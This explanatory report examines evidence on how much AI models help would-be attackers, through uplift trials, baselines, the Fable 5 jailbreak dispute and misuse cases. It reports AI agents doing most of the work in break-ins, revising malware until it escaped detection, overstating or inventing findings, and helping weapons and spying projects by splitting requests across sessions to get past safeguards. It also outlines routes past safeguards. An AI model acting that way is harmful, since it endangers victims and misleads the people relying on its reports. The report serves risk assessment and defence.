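| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Wrote answers about biological threats | Reduced in a research version of GPT-4 | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 in each group | Wrote weapons plans | Removed | 2.53 times the score with Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Answered biology questions | On | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer |
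| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Safety classifiers off | No significant difference on the main measure |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | Wrote attack plans | Not stated | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

RAND's result is therefore weak evidence about what its models could have done without safeguards. By contrast, the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues gained a lot even with the safeguards on, and would probably have gained at least as much on the same questions with them off.

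Hong and colleagues turned off the classifiers but don't report removing the models' refusal training. That training may have made little difference, because the tasks were harmless, ordinary laboratory exercises.

None of these results includes a measured jailbreak tax, so someone who needed a jailbreak might get less help than Anthropic's participants did.

### People who already know some biology

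The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training could benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 figures fit this, since the experts' accuracy rose by more than three times as much as the students', though neither gain was significant. In the laboratory trial, prior experience didn't noticeably change how much models helped people grow cells. But nearly everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists.

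Anthropic has since run planning trials with specialists. On a written virology task, PhD-level participants who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In trials reported in April 2026 with the system card for Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with a model scored 0.64 on average, and those without one scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The trial of Mythos 5 with ten chemists also found significant uplift.

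These gains in written work are much more consistent than the early trials' results, though the company that makes the model ran all three trials. The gains also don't show whether the experts would have done better in the laboratory. An expert is less likely than a novice to ruin a good plan through clumsiness, so more of the improvement on paper might carry over to laboratory work. But an expert may already know how to solve the practical problems that a model could help with.

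In reflections published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial argues that trials with experts will be substantially harder (METR, 2026). Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and dual-use research needs closer oversight. Even the trial with novices cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

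The METR post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers carry out before each release. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

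## Whether the output adds to what is already available

Google defended Gemini's answers to Kevin Esvelt as harmless public information. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI describes its open-weight model's knowledge of chemistry as general, publicly available science. Companies often respond to worries about dangerous output in this way, and the argument has three steps:

1. The information is already public.
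2. An attacker can get public information without the model.
3. The model's answer therefore adds nothing.

The conclusion is sound if both premises are true of the whole answer, but often they are true only of its parts.

### Public, but hard to put together

A reviewer can find a published source for every sentence in an answer without finding the whole answer anywhere. Similarly, a traveller crossing a rural county on six buses from six companies can find every timetable online, but still has to work out which companies serve the route, select the current timetables, combine them into connections that work, and correct a misprinted departure time. If three versions of each timetable are online and only one is current, only one of the 3⁶ = 729 possible sets is fully current. Someone who has driven the route for years can spot the old timetables at a glance, so using the same public information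 takes them far less effort.

A chatbot can do this work for the user, as OpenAI warned about GPT-4, but it can also do it badly. The steps in the gpt-oss answers that Stef Batalis read didn't seem to fit together, and chemists had to correct Mythos 5's figures.

Most biology benchmarks measure only whether an answer is right. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, describe one that also excludes questions an ordinary search could easily answer. They collected more than 7,000 possible questions about bacterial weapons and kept 1,010 after removing these and duplicates and doing further quality checks.

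In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) put the questions to an unnamed open-source model, using jailbreaks to reduce refusals. Fifteen specialists rated the answers. The table shows the share of answers that met each standard, grouped by why search had fallen short.

| Why search fell short | At least almost completely accurate | Covered all essential steps |
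|---|---|---|
| The answer may not be on the web | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| The question needed analysis as well as searching | 62.7% | 13.7% |
| Finding everything would have taken a long time, possibly hours | 63.5% | 11.6% |
| Search gave a wrong answer | 62.1% | 13.6% |
| All questions | 62.8% | 13.0% |

The model's accuracy was similar whatever the reason. The specialists rated its answers 1.6 out of 5 for novelty on average, where 1 means exact repetition of existing facts or ideas. The answers therefore consisted largely of known material, even though someone with a search engine couldn't easily have put them together. This is evidence that public information isn't always accessible to an attacker.

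However, few of the answers were complete. Only 1.0% scored at least 8 out of 10 on each of accuracy, completeness and danger to the public, and the researchers judged the model's overall risk to be relatively low.

The ratings don't measure uplift directly, because the study had no comparison group answering the same questions with a search engine. The researchers had checked each question against search with one bacterium named, but some of the questions they gave the model named a different one. The specialists also had no answer key, and even a specialist can struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one when the answer may not be on the web.

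### What to compare an answer with

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with the model and some baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. Beam scored 52% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and the significance of that score depends heavily on which of four baselines it is compared with.

| Baseline | Score on the virology test | Beam's lead |
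|---|---|---|
| Novices without a model | 5.1% | 47 points |
| Virologists | 21.1% | 31 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025 | 40.7% | 11 points |
| GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model | 56.4% | None (4 points behind) |

The scores for the novices and gpt-oss-120b come from other versions of the test, so those two gaps are approximate.

Gupta and colleagues compared a model with a search engine in their planning trial. This kind of comparison shows what the model adds for someone who has no AI. The baseline is the simplest to understand, but it applies to fewer people as chatbot use grows.

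An older model is a better baseline for finding out what has recently become possible. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, 2026) reports that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks, and an average over all tasks could hide those gains.

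A chatbot that only matches an expert could still help most attackers a great deal, because they can't ask a virologist, who might refuse or call the police. It could help a state laboratory less, since the laboratory already employs virologists.

The most lenient baseline for a new model is usually the best open-weight model already available to download. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models. Microsoft explicitly considers what a model adds beyond existing open-weight models. Amazon looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

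Meta's definition is stricter, because a model reaches the critical threshold only if a specified threat "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means two equally dangerous models could both fall short of the threshold, because the threat could occur with either one.

### Beam compared with other open-weight models

Reflection released Beam in November 2026, after comparing it with 12 other open-weight models. The company rates Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. By its definition, a "Limited" model doesn't materially favour attackers over defenders or expand the range of threats relative to comparable open-weight models.

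| Biology test | Beam | Experts' reference score | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology, text questions | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |

Beam's scores look ordinary beside those of other open-weight models, though they were well above the experts' reference on all four tests. Even on the pathogen test, where Beam came first, the top five models were within one percentage point of each other, and all 13 models beat the experts' reference score. On WMDP-Chem, Beam scored 62.4%, and the models' scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%.

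Reflection also ran a small trial with people who had no science background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show what either model adds to a search engine. The scores of zero are still reassuring, because a group with only internet access couldn't have scored lower. But if one novice in ten could do as well as the best Kimi K3 user, that would matter more than the average, and ten people are too few to tell whether that is the case.

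Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested the cybersecurity capabilities of Reflection's Beam. Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of separate tasks, depending on the category, but completed no attack scenario from start to finish. Irregular concluded that the version it tested did not materially change the threat.

Six of the 12 models in the comparison come from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which got an F for risk assessment in the *AI Safety Index*. Reflection's results suggest that Beam adds little to what those companies have already released, but they don't suggest that those releases were safe.

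### How the baseline rises

Now that Beam is public, the next developer can include it in the comparison. Suppose developers release a new model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a tenth over the best model already available. Each release looks nearly harmless, but after ten of them the chance is about 2.6 times as high as at the start:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI (the technology of 2023, for example), from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes existing AI models. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look acceptable even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

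Williams and colleagues also describe a faster way for standards to fall, in which one careless company releases a dangerous model and its competitors cite it as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent this. The company may relax its safeguards after another developer's release only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

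Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a baseline that includes one can't easily fall again. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends more cautious capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, also developed GLM-5.2, the model with the highest virology score in Reflection's comparison.

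There is a reasonable case for counting existing models as part of what is already available. If an equally capable model is free to download, withholding another may add little protection while depriving many people of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed standard could hold back a developer whose competitors are less careful.

But an attacker who can't use one model won't necessarily switch to another. Williams and colleagues point out that a second model makes the first one's help redundant only if the attacker knows the second could help, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both together. An open-weight model may be free to download, but running the largest ones takes expensive hardware and technical skill, so some attackers would find it much easier to use a chatbot they already had.

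### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a disagreement over whether a model's output added anything new led to the withdrawal of two of the most capable models available. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the researchers' report, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about the report on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted the government that night or the next morning.

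Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat in any detail. That evening, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

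#### What each side claimed

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that it had seen a demonstration involving a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

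Anthropic later reported, from more detailed tests, that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in Anthropic's study of the jailbreak tax.

Government officials described a much more serious problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. They also accused Anthropic of not taking their concerns seriously, which a source close to the company denied. Another official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level.

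The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared the answers in Amazon's report with what other models could produce, while the officials worried about what else the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Those answers might add nothing to what other models can produce even if the same jailbreak could produce something much worse. Neither news report includes evidence that it could.

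#### How strong the evidence was

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She considered the model's help a normal part of defending software. Anthropic had shown her the report, but hers is still the most useful outside assessment because she had seen the evidence and spoke on the record.

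CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also examined Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the improved versions were extraordinarily strong. This assessment of the safeguards doesn't confirm that weaker models could find the same flaws.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but the company doesn't say what instructions it gave the other models or how many attempts they had. Finding a flaw is also easier for someone who already knows which software contains it. A fairer comparison would give each model the same software, budget and instructions, without any hint about the known flaws.

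Anthropic said the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work, but its published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits. If the exploit demonstration counts as developing an exploit, the safeguards failed to block something they were supposed to stop, even though weaker models could write equivalent code.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

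The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had blocked the technique by then, so the decision doesn't show who was right about the original risk.

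### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The case showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers cybersecurity and has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
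- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

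Anthropic's and the government's accounts of the Fable 5 jailbreak lead to very different scores.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the government officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same output | High, because it opened abilities beyond other models |
| Breadth | Narrow | Broad |
| Ease of weaponization | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | Probably moderate | Probably moderate |

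These scores are illustrative, since Anthropic hasn't published an official score for the case. Company officials called the jailbreak relatively simple, but Amazon's report included an exploit demonstration for only one of the flaws, so turning the others into attacks would have taken more work. Amazon's researchers had the technique within about two days of the release, which suggests that other specialists could have found it too. According to Anthropic, the capability gain was zero, which makes the level 0 regardless of these other factors.

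Reviewers therefore need to test capability gain carefully. If they look only at the examples they receive, a powerful jailbreak could score zero because its discoverer tried it on easy targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Trying the jailbreak on harder targets, with the government's testers watching, would have addressed the officials' main concern more directly.

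The criterion also matches the argument Anthropic had just used to defend Fable 5, so the company has an interest in how the industry applies it. Amazon's report started the dispute, so its part in drafting the standard provides some protection against bias.

A score on the scale also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a real and very serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The discovery would have been severe then, because the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

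In that example, the lower score reflects better protection, because defenders can now find the flaw with an ordinary scanner. But a score could also fall because several new models can find a flaw that nobody has fixed. The jailbreak would then add less, even though more people could attack the software. Anthropic argues that widely available models should still be allowed to find such flaws, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix, but this is true only if defenders fix the flaws in time.

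## What records of real misuse show

Tests of a model show what someone could do with its output, but to show that someone used it, investigators need evidence from outside the conversation, such as stolen data, a test flight or a suspect's workshop. Even that evidence may not show that the output helped. Someone who acts months after asking a chatbot for instructions may have followed them, taken another person's advice or used a method they already knew.

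Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which report on accounts they have banned, and from police and prosecutors, who describe what they found on suspects' devices. The companies can read what their models wrote, but they often can't see what the user did next. Investigators have published little about what the models wrote, though they can see the damage.

### Three routes to a model's help

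Suppose a hotel clerk may not give out keys to other guests' rooms. A thief can talk the clerk into breaking the rule, pose as a guest who has lost a key, or ask for a floor plan, which the clerk gives to anyone. People who misuse AI models have similar choices:

- A *true jailbreak* gets the model to answer a request that is openly dangerous.
- A *concealed purpose* makes a request look acceptable, and it would be acceptable if what the user said or implied about it were true.
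- A *permitted dual-use request* is one that the developer has decided to allow, because blocking it would also stop legitimate work.

The route to an answer affects its likely quality. A permitted question asked plainly avoids the jailbreak tax, the drop in answer quality that a jailbreak can cause. A request that hides its purpose may avoid it too, although the answer then can't address problems specific to the real purpose. The route also affects which safeguards would stop the misuse. A classifier can block an openly dangerous request, but it can do little when a request is dangerous only because of who is asking.

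Researchers, not criminals, found the jailbreak in the Fable 5 case. Where Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains how people got help with weapons or spying, it mostly describes the other two routes. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls this September report the company's most detailed account of Claude misuse. In one case, someone in Iran used Claude to build software to spy on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when each request looked harmless on its own.

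The report's clearest jailbreaks came from an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning, and the answers it got weren't hazardous in themselves. The lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Many users in the report also used resellers or stolen accounts to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. This gives a person access to the model but doesn't turn off its refusals or the classifiers.

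### Break-ins at real organisations

Hacking gives the clearest evidence that a model's output worked, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, though there may have been others it couldn't confirm.

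The operators posed as security professionals testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

But Claude frequently overstated its findings to the attackers and occasionally invented them. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some checks are quick, though, since trying a stolen password takes only seconds. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the findings were false, and the 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

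The September 2026 report describes larger thefts. In one case, Russian-speaking hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They took email records from at least eight organisations and the complete design software for a drone's vision system. From a North African government authority, they copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. The hackers used AI at every stage. When security products detected their malware, AI agents revised it until it escaped detection, using the detection results to check their work without a person's help.

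Anthropic suspects the hackers in another group of cases are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The hackers also claimed they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic doesn't say that it confirmed this.

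Anthropic says operators in such attacks often give the AI agent a general goal and may not understand the systems they are breaking into. The agent carries out the attack for them, as agents did in AISI's simulated networks.

The company concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best example is a French-speaking activist who apparently worked alone against European political organisations. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and used it successfully against at least four websites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some including people's political opinions.

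Other cases fit the conclusion less well. Two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Anthropic uses "uplift" in this report to mean the extra harm people caused by using AI, and it judges this by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Nobody ran the same campaigns without Claude, so Anthropic's assessments of uplift are estimates.

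#### Outside support for the accounts

Anthropic names no victims in its November 2025 report, so readers can't ask them what happened. The Russian case has better support. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It also says Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. Microsoft's report is good evidence that the attacks were real, but it doesn't confirm that Claude did as much of the work as Anthropic says, because victims and security companies usually see the attack and not the conversation behind it.

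In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the hackers posted stolen data on a public website to pressure the victim to pay, so others could in principle confirm the theft. Anthropic doesn't name that victim either.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The telecoms company Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, but the data came from Anthropic.

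### Five biological research projects

The September report also describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Subject | What the safeguards did | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests about a grant application | Later edited some of the project's research documents |
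| Avian influenza | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Allowed it | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins | Largely allowed it, by design | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new molecules |
| Other toxins and a viral protein | Largely allowed it, by design | Helped redesign toxins by computer and write progress reports |

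Some press coverage made stronger claims than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons". The Nightly's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story, quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who called the users state-sponsored weapons developers. Weber had reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, but the published version doesn't identify anyone as a weapons developer. All five projects could also serve medicine or public health.

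#### Requests that the classifier blocked

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to make the virus spread more easily and better evade immunity. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer later added a system that sent sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this system because the developer presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

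A user blocked by one company may therefore still have gotten an answer from another model. Anthropic can't tell from its own records how good the other models' answers were. It banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days.

In the influenza case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. The company estimates that the two models gave "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design", and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

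Anthropic described Claude's help to the researcher as clerical, but few scientists would describe designing a study that way. Haiku 4.5 also scored about twice the virologists' average on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, though under generous settings. The score and Anthropic's description could both be right, because a model can answer separate questions better than a virologist and still add little for a researcher who already has colleagues, a laboratory and a plan. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and nobody compared the researcher's progress with and without Claude.

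#### Requests that the classifier allowed

In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and fallback options for a grant application. The classifier allowed this because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus. But knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is useful both for weakening the virus and for preserving or strengthening its ability to evade. A grant application isn't a laboratory protocol, and Anthropic doesn't report whether a specialist judged the draft sound.

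The last two cases went ahead largely because the classifier was not designed to stop them. Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, while these researchers were designing new molecules, mostly for stated medical purposes. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. The instruction looks suspicious, though scientists also keep unpublished work vague for ordinary reasons. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for breaking its regional rules.

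Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in this kind of work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The company doesn't take the five cases as evidence that Claude is making a biological attack imminent. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

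### A failed weapons test in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen came closer to putting Claude's output to use. According to the September report, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. It was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, and Claude helped write and test the software that steers and stabilises the weapons. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code and another reviewing it.

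Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session revealed its full intent.

The group then test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours, the members returned to Claude to work out what had gone wrong, from which Anthropic infers that the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

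The rocket's failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code. A rocket can fail because of its software, its motor, a loose connection or a mistake in assembly, and Anthropic's account doesn't identify the cause. A success would also have been hard to interpret, since Anthropic says the people in its weapons cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Claude probably saved the group programming time, but Anthropic can't say how far they would have got with ordinary programmers instead.

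The group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so it could keep some of the benefit after Anthropic banned its accounts.

In a separate case, a Russia-based team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Passing a simulation is better evidence that software works than the code looking right, but a simulation can leave out conditions that would make the drones fail in the air.

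### A poison plot and three explosions

In the criminal cases, investigators have said that suspects consulted AI but have released little about the answers.

In November 2025, Indian police arrested a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad whom they accused of preparing the poison ricin for a terrorist attack. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the doctor had looked for information already online. Google said it didn't have enough information to comment.

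ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) quotes an official as saying that the process used to make the unfinished poison seemed "perfect", but that investigators didn't yet know how pure the product was. Forensic scientists still had the samples at the time, so the remark is weak evidence that the method was correct. It also isn't clear that the method came from a chatbot.

The doctor had other possible sources. ThePrint notes that poisons such as ricin come up often in the literature of the Islamic State affiliate the accused allegedly worked for. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency charged the doctor and two others in May 2026 and described foreign handlers and a home laboratory. Neither that article nor News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror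 plot* (2026) mentions AI. Chavda (2026) reports in *અમદાવાદ* that a court refused the doctor bail in August, partly on the grounds that a medical professional must have known how serious ricin is.

People were also trying to make ricin long before chatbots. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the poison was crude and impure. An AI model would have to help with that problem to be useful to a plotter, and the published evidence doesn't show whether any model has.

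On New Year's Day 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion. Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025) reports that police found ChatGPT searches about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to ABC News (2025), police said the soldier had also tried to work out how much explosive he needed. OpenAI told ABC that ChatGPT had given publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activities.

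Seven people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel had almost no damage. The sheriff thought the soldier had probably planned something more destructive, but the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force (Fortune, 2025). The limited damage therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Fox News reports that the final local police report added few details and that the federal government has taken over the investigation.

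The Palm Springs bomb was much more destructive. In May 2025, a California man set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic, killing himself, injuring numerous people and destroying its building. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* says that records from an AI chat application show that the bomber researched how to make powerful explosions. It doesn't name the application or describe its answers.

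That research took place in January, nearly four months before the attack. Three days after the research, an associate came to stay for two weeks, and the two men allegedly ran experiments in a garage. Prosecutors also accused the associate of supplying large quantities of material for explosives. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them. The bomb worked, but the bomber could have learned how to make it from the chatbot, the associate, the experiments or some combination of them.

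Investigators have made a similar claim about the car bomb that killed 12 people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites official sources who say that one of the accused misused an AI platform.

### How cases reach the public

Anthropic says the cases in its September report aren't typical misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. The 832 accounts in its study of cyber threats are also only some of those it banned. Neither collection can therefore show how often misuse succeeds.

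Even a report on every detected case could overstate how often misuse succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. Of these, 900 get useless answers and give up within a day, while the other 100 get working help and carry on for weeks, which makes them easier to notice. If the company detects 1% of the first group and half of the second, it finds nine failures and 50 successes. About 85% of the detected cases would be successes, although only 10% of attempts succeeded.

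The record can also be biased in the other direction. Anthropic argues that people who state a harmful aim openly are usually not very sophisticated, and that skilled users hide it. If so, the most capable users are the most likely to be missing from the record. The chikungunya researchers' platform used a service that retained no data from its conversations, which made it harder to see what they had asked. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, no company sees their conversations. One Chinese developer of military software in Anthropic's report was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude.

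Companies also choose what to disclose. A newspaper, not OpenAI, revealed ChatGPT users' questions about poisons. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing cases in which its safeguards failed. But its report also supports policies the company already favours, such as regional restrictions and special access for trusted users, and outsiders can't check its choice of cases.

None of these records has a control group, but bans could provide a rough substitute. If a group slows down after losing access to a model, the model was probably helping. Other companies and security researchers would have to track the group after the ban, because the company that bans an account usually can't see what the user does next. The comparison would fail if the group switched to another model, as the chikungunya platform did even before Anthropic banned its accounts.
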